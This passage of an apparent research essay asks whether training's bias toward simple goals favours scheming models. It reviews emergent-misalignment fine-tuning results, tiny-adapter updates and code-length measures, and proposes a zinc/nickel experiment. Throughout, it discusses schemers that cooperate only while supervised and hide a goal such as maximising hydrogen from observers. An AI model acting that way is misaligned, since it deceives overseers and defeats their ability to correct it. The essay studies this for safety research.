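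Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review in a positive tone if the target cue was present and in a negative tone if it wasn't. In one task the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious cue was the word "review". After training in which the two cues always agreed, models did better on prompts where the cues disagreed if the target was relatively easy to extract. In three tasks with increasingly hard targets, models learned to ignore the spurious cue once 1%, 5% and 50% of the training examples, respectively, counted against it. The researchers left out runs in which training failed to produce a good policy and tested only one pair of cues at a time.

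This evidence is slightly more relevant to schemers, because the cue affects what the model does and not only which label it gives. But the models are small and old. The differences in code length are also often large, and nobody has shown that a difference of a few bits would predict anything.

### Recent work on what fine-tuning adds

Recent studies of language models have instead used code length to find out whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or draws out an ability it already has. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) start the prequential code from a pretrained model, then subtract from its total length the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new examples. The remainder measures how much useful information the model absorbed from the fine-tuning data. With random labels it is about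 zero on average, because nothing the model could learn from them would help with new examples. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, so two ways of training the same model on the same data can give different values.

Donoway and colleagues point out that if a model already has many rules, one example may be enough to settle which one it should apply. Code length comes closest to pointer cost in this case. A model that starts with 1,024 equally likely rules needs ten bits to single one out, however complicated the rules are. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of language models and finds that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach much of its maximum performance.

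Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the length of the whole program that adapts a model, not the length of the labels. They look for the shortest Python program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to the model's weights. A program of 4,358 bits was enough to raise the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on a test of school mathematics. The pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation.

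That is very small next to the size of the model, but it is only an upper limit, since a shorter program might exist. It is also too coarse to settle a dispute about ten bits. Two extra characters in an uncompressed script take 16 bits, so a longer variable name could outweigh the schemer's whole advantage.

### Reading a concept and pursuing it

Starting from a pretrained network brings code length nearer to C(goal | world model), because the network has already learned the concepts and the code only has to cover what is missing. Voita and Titov's results indicate how much difference this makes. They compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the lowest layer. Encoding phrase-type labels took 570,000 bits with the first trained layer above the lowest, and about 1,081,000 with the random version of that layer. Marty and colleagues likewise suggest that pretraining shortens the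 model part of the code for complex solutions before fine-tuning starts. If researchers measure two cues on the same pretrained network, its existing knowledge counts equally towards both.

A probe for honesty learns to classify statements as honest or not, and its code length measures how easily a classifier can get that information from the network. Making honesty a goal would mean connecting the concept to whatever selects the model's actions, which the probe does not do. A schemer also has the concept, so a probe might be able to read it as easily from a schemer as from an aligned model.

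Lovering and colleagues argue that probes measure a pretrained network's inductive bias, and *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) builds a framework on a similar idea. If they are right, concepts that a probe can easily read out are also more likely to control behaviour. But a network can represent a feature without preferring it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that the language model RoBERTa learned useful grammatical features early in pretraining, but needed much more data before it preferred them to superficial ones.

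Responding to a cue also differs from pursuing a goal. In all these experiments the cue is in the input, and the model only has to react to it. A schemer that wants hydrogen may get prompts that never mention hydrogen, and would have to judge its plans by how much hydrogen they eventually produce. A probe that detects the topic of a sentence doesn't measure how much complexity this requires.

Measuring fine-tuning instead of a probe gets closer to behaviour, since fine-tuning can change what a model does. But the code length still depends on the labels, and the length of an adaptation program depends on the score it has to reach. So, like the smallest-network measure, neither length can distinguish a schemer from an aligned model.

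## Measuring what a goal costs inside a pretrained model

No experiment has yet measured how much it takes to change a model's goal, given what the model has already learned. The closest work is on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it behave badly in others too. At least two solutions fit such data, "be harmful on this subject" and "be harmful", and researchers have compared how much each changes the same pretrained model.

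### Bad medical advice

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. They wanted to compare this general solution with a narrow one, which would give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce a narrow solution. The model still became generally misaligned when there were five good examples for every bad one. At twelve to one, general misalignment disappeared, but so did nearly all the bad medical advice.

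The researchers succeeded by penalising changes to the model's answers outside medicine. The penalty was the KL divergence, which measures how much one model's predictions differ from another's. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models seemed misaligned only in medicine, but showed general misalignment when the researchers scaled up the changes to the models' weights.

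They trained a narrow and a general version of each of three kinds of change, all at layer 24 of the model's 48. Two were adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original network stays fixed. A rank-one adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of one column of numbers and one row, so it can alter a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A rank-32 adapter uses 32 such pairs. The third kind, a steering vector, is a single list of numbers added to the network's activity.

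They first scaled each change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each norm (the overall size of the change). The narrow solutions typically reached their lowest loss at a larger norm, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

To test stability, they mixed noise into each change *x*:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where *y* is random and perpendicular to *x*, and ε sets the amount of noise. The loss of the narrow solutions rose faster in all three set-ups. The narrow solutions also didn't last. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the models became generally misaligned.

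One comparison gave the opposite result, with the general solution's predictions diverging from the original chat model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did. This held on both medical and general questions, although the penalty applied only outside medicine.

### What the two solutions cost

Some of these results follow from the design. Training for the general solution minimised only the loss on medical data, while training for the narrow one also penalised changes to other answers. The general solution should therefore reach a lower loss, and removing the penalty should move the narrow solution towards it. The simplicity argument describes a different case, in which both models fit the training data equally well.

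Comparing the norms is fairer. In this model, the general solution ("be harmful") typically reached a lower loss at a smaller norm than the narrow one ("be harmful about medicine only"), so it could match the narrow solution's best loss with a smaller change to the weights. However, a better training method might find a narrow solution with a smaller norm, so this comparison may overestimate the change that the narrow goal requires.

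In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow model needs a filter to recognise medical questions, and that it incurs a high loss whenever the filter misses one. A commenter doubted this, because language models recognise medical questions easily. Another pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice while following a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. Learning to follow that instruction everywhere may be easier than learning when to follow it.

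If conditions make a goal more complex, schemers seem less likely, since they behave well only while they are supervised. But the commenter who made the point about the instruction added that some personalities are inherently conditional, such as that of a model that games its training. A schemer doesn't need a separate condition added to its goal if it can work out from the goal itself when to cooperate. The medical experiment didn't test this kind of condition.

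The table applies the five requirements for a complexity measure to the three comparisons.

| Requirement | Norm needed for a given loss | Sensitivity to noise | KL divergence on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training favours low values | Plausible | Plausible | No, in this experiment |
| Definition independent of the prior | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Can separate models that behave identically in training | Yes | Yes | Only on text unlike the training data |
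| Counts only what the goal adds | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A gap implies a definite preference | No | No | No |

If weight decay applies to the adapter, training favors a small norm. Sensitivity to noise is closely related to the learning coefficient, so the theory of Bayesian learning supports it, but like that coefficient it does not capture the details of a schemer's goal. KL divergence fails the first requirement because training favored the solution with about twice as much divergence.

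All three comparisons start from the same pretrained model, so they leave out the knowledge that both solutions share. They still count everything fine-tuning changes besides the goal, such as tone. None of them measures how much more likely a solution becomes when its norm is, say, 10% smaller.

### How robust the effect is

Several studies from 2026 question how much one can conclude from emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. Forty good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also did not find the sudden shift in the adapter's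 weights that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment.

The measurements are fragile too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can reflect lost ability rather than changed behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents the effect, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. A model that appears narrow on one set of questions might therefore appear general on another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the format of the training data can also greatly change the effect's strength, even when the content stays the same.

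These criticisms apply to how often models misbehave and how long the effect lasts. None of the critics repeated the comparison of norms, and Rao and colleagues did reproduce the basic effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) also looked for an alternative to the general solution. They varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice, hoping that some runs would fit the data equally well with less general misalignment. They found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the general solution is hard to avoid, at least by this method.

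How hard a solution is to learn depends on the model's prior training as well as on the solution itself. Zhang and colleagues predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between test questions from the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) controlled the prior training directly by pretraining small networks on an artificial language. Misalignment spread further from tasks the network had learned well. For a hard task, it also spread further when more of the pretraining examples were misaligned.

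Askin and colleagues also sorted natural-language prompts by domain, such as medicine or finance, and by task, such as giving advice or summarising. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another domain than to another task in the same domain. This may partly explain why the narrow solution was hard to learn. Turner and colleagues wanted misalignment confined to medicine, but misalignment confined to giving advice might have been easier for the model to learn.

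### Thirteen parameters

Another way to estimate the cost of a change is to train as few parameters as possible. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this by restricting fine-tuning to a small number of directions:

new weights = pretrained weights + P(θ).

Here θ is a list of *d* trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights. They raised *d* until the model reached 90% of its score from training every weight. For the language model RoBERTa-Large, training 207 numbers was enough to reach this threshold on recognising whether two sentences are paraphrases. The threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because if full training gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%, and guessing between two possible answers is already right half the time.

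Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret *d* as the description length of the task given the pretrained model. Anyone who has that model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from the 207 numbers and the seed for the random rule, which together take up less than a kilobyte. They also found that *d* fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower for larger models. This description length is close to the quantity that the simplicity argument requires, but it measures a task instead of a goal.

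More recent updates are much smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7.6-billion-parameter model on mathematical word problems, adjusting only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper uses a baseline from earlier work that puts the model at 88% before this training. On harder tests, training 196 parameters gave most of the improvement that full training did. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

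A small adapter can also produce general misalignment. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* describes a case where a single rank-one adapter was enough. The paper also reports models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the most misaligned open model in the original research. But a rank-one adapter contains thousands of parameters, and nobody has shown that 13 would be enough.

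### Why a small update is only an upper limit

A successful update with 13 parameters shows that 13 are enough within one family of adapters. Another family might need only five. Aghajanyan and colleagues expect the true minimum for their tasks to be much lower than their estimates, because they searched along random directions. We can't use upper limits like these to determine which of two goals needs fewer parameters. If one needs at most 13 and the other at most 20, the true minimums could be 12 and 5.

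The count also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters on worked solutions instead of by reinforcement learning, accuracy reached only 83%. Matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. They suggest that imitation makes a model store irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas reward identifies what matters. The count also varies by model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

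A small update may exist even if ordinary training doesn't find it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. They rounded the tiny adapter's numbers and measured its size in bits. The tiny adapters kept 84–97% of the performance and were on average almost 15,000 times more compressible. Training a tiny adapter by reinforcement learning from the start gave lower rewards.

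They use a prior that halves an update's probability with each extra bit in its description, which is Hubinger's rule applied to changes in a pretrained model. But they use this prior to guarantee how well the model will do on new problems. The guarantee holds whatever procedure produced the update, so it gives no evidence that training tends to produce short updates.

Low-rank adapters might even create the preference that researchers want to measure. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* proposes that limiting the size of an update pushes a model towards a broad change of personality, because the update has too little room to learn a specific skill. Turner and colleagues found the general solution more efficient at rank 32 as well as rank 1, which is some evidence against this, but they didn't compare solutions that changed all the weights.

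A model's behaviour can also change without a change in its goals. Morris and colleagues suggest that their model already had the mathematical knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Some changes don't even require new weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how harmful examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment if the prompt leads the model to continue the pattern. A rank-one adapter and a page of text could produce the same bad answers, and neither result would show that the model had acquired a goal.

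Measuring how much a model learns from its fine-tuning data wouldn't solve this. Donoway and colleagues show with a simple model that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs contributes only about π × Δ bits per example to their measure. A schemer's goal that changes the answer by ten bits on one input in a million would contribute 0.00001 bits per example, and a goal that affects none of the inputs in the data would contribute zero.

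### A direct test

Researchers have seen agents adopt one of two goals that training rewarded equally. In the CoinRun game experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the agent headed for the right-hand edge of the level instead of the coin. Nobody had an independent measure of either goal's complexity, although going right sounds simpler than finding a coin. Calling the edge simpler because the agent chose it would only show simplicity in the trivial sense.

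A direct test would measure the complexity first and start with a model that already has both concepts. Suppose a pretrained language model runs a simulated factory, and the two candidate goals are to increase the factory's stock of zinc and to increase its stock of nickel. The test would have four steps.

1. Estimate each pointer cost, the extra description needed to make the concept a goal. Researchers would train one copy of the model to pursue only zinc and another to pursue only nickel, then find the smallest update that works for each. They would repeat this with several families of adapters and keep only pairs of concepts that every family ranks in the same order.
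2. Match the concepts in other respects. They should be equally common in the pretraining text, equally prominent in the prompts, and equally easy for a probe to read from the network.
3. Train many fresh copies on decisions where every plan changes both stocks by the same amount, so that either goal earns full reward.
4. Offer each copy plans that increase one stock at the expense of the other. Some prompts should mention neither metal, so that the model has to work out which plan serves its goal and can't just react to a word.

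Researchers would then repeat this procedure for many pairs of concepts, some with large gaps in pointer cost and some with small ones. The table gives the expected number of runs, out of 100, that adopt the goal with the lower pointer cost.

| Gap in pointer cost | Each bit halves the probability | Every ten bits halve it | Gap is negligible next to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 67 | 52 | 50 |
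| 3 bits | 89 | 55 | 50 |
| 10 bits | more than 99 | 67 | 50 |

With 100 runs, chance alone would often produce anything from 40 to 60. The experiment could therefore detect Hubinger's rule even at a gap of one bit if researchers could measure the gap that precisely, but at present they can't. An update of 13 parameters takes 208 bits, so the first tests would need pairs with much larger gaps.

If models usually adopted the goal with the lower pointer cost, and did so more often as the gap grew, this would be the first evidence from goals for the premise that training selects the simpler model. It would also provide the missing conversion from a difference in bits to the odds that a model adopts one goal over another. Researchers would still have to estimate the pointer costs of schemers' goals to find out whether they are lower than the specified goal's.

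If even a large gap made no difference, the smallest updates might be a poor measure of pointer cost, or pointer cost might not affect which goal training produces. Either way, a defender of the simplicity argument could no longer appeal to this measure. The result wouldn't affect the counting argument, because that argument doesn't depend on any single goal having a low pointer cost.

Researchers could also relax the matching by mentioning zinc in the prompts more often than nickel. If models then adopted zinc even when nickel was much simpler, prominence would matter more than simplicity. That would favor both the specified goal and reward, since training makes both prominent.

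Copies might instead disagree with one another depending on which metal came up early in training. This would favour Hubinger's other picture of inductive bias, in which the order of learning matters. Or a copy might prefer zinc in some kinds of decision and nickel in others, in which case it has a collection of habits and no single goal for a pointer to specify.

Estimating pointer cost by training is partly circular, like the smallest-network measure, and measuring each concept separately limits the circularity in both cases. An estimate based on the network's circuits would be more independent, but current methods give very different sizes for the same circuit.

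### The hydrogen prediction

Zinc and nickel are both part of the factory's training. The simplicity argument makes a bolder prediction about goals that are not part of training. In Carlsmith's example, if the path that training takes doesn't matter, very strong selection for simple goals gives a model trained only on gold coins the goal of maximising hydrogen.

Which goal is simplest depends on the pretrained model, not on the task, so copies of one model trained on coins, chess and drug design should all end up with the same goal. Researchers could test this, but the test would be harder than the one with zinc and nickel, because a model that schemes for hydrogen has a reason to hide it. They would have to convince the model that nobody was watching, or find its goal by examining the network.

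*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports a result that looks similar, in which fine-tuning on different narrow datasets changes the weights in similar directions. But all those datasets contain harmful behaviour, so the models converged on something their training had in common. To resemble the hydrogen case, they would have had to converge on something absent from all the datasets.

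Carlsmith notes that most stories about schemers involve goals closer to training, such as getting gold things for all time. Humans also fit the prediction poorly, since what people want is obviously connected to the reproductive success that evolution selected for. He allows that evolution may be heavily path-dependent, which would make it a weak guide to a process that isn't.

Strong selection for simplicity might remove the motive for scheming. A schemer cooperates partly to stop training from changing its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones whatever the model does, cooperation won't protect a goal that isn't already the simplest. Hubinger replied that a model might still cooperate because the inductive biases could turn out to favour it. Carlsmith doubts that this would persuade a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest.

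A defender of the simplicity argument can avoid the hydrogen prediction by saying that training selects only weakly for simplicity, but then a schemer's advantage of a few bits would matter little. The defender can also avoid it by considering only goals that training makes prominent, but this removes much of the schemer's wider choice of goals.
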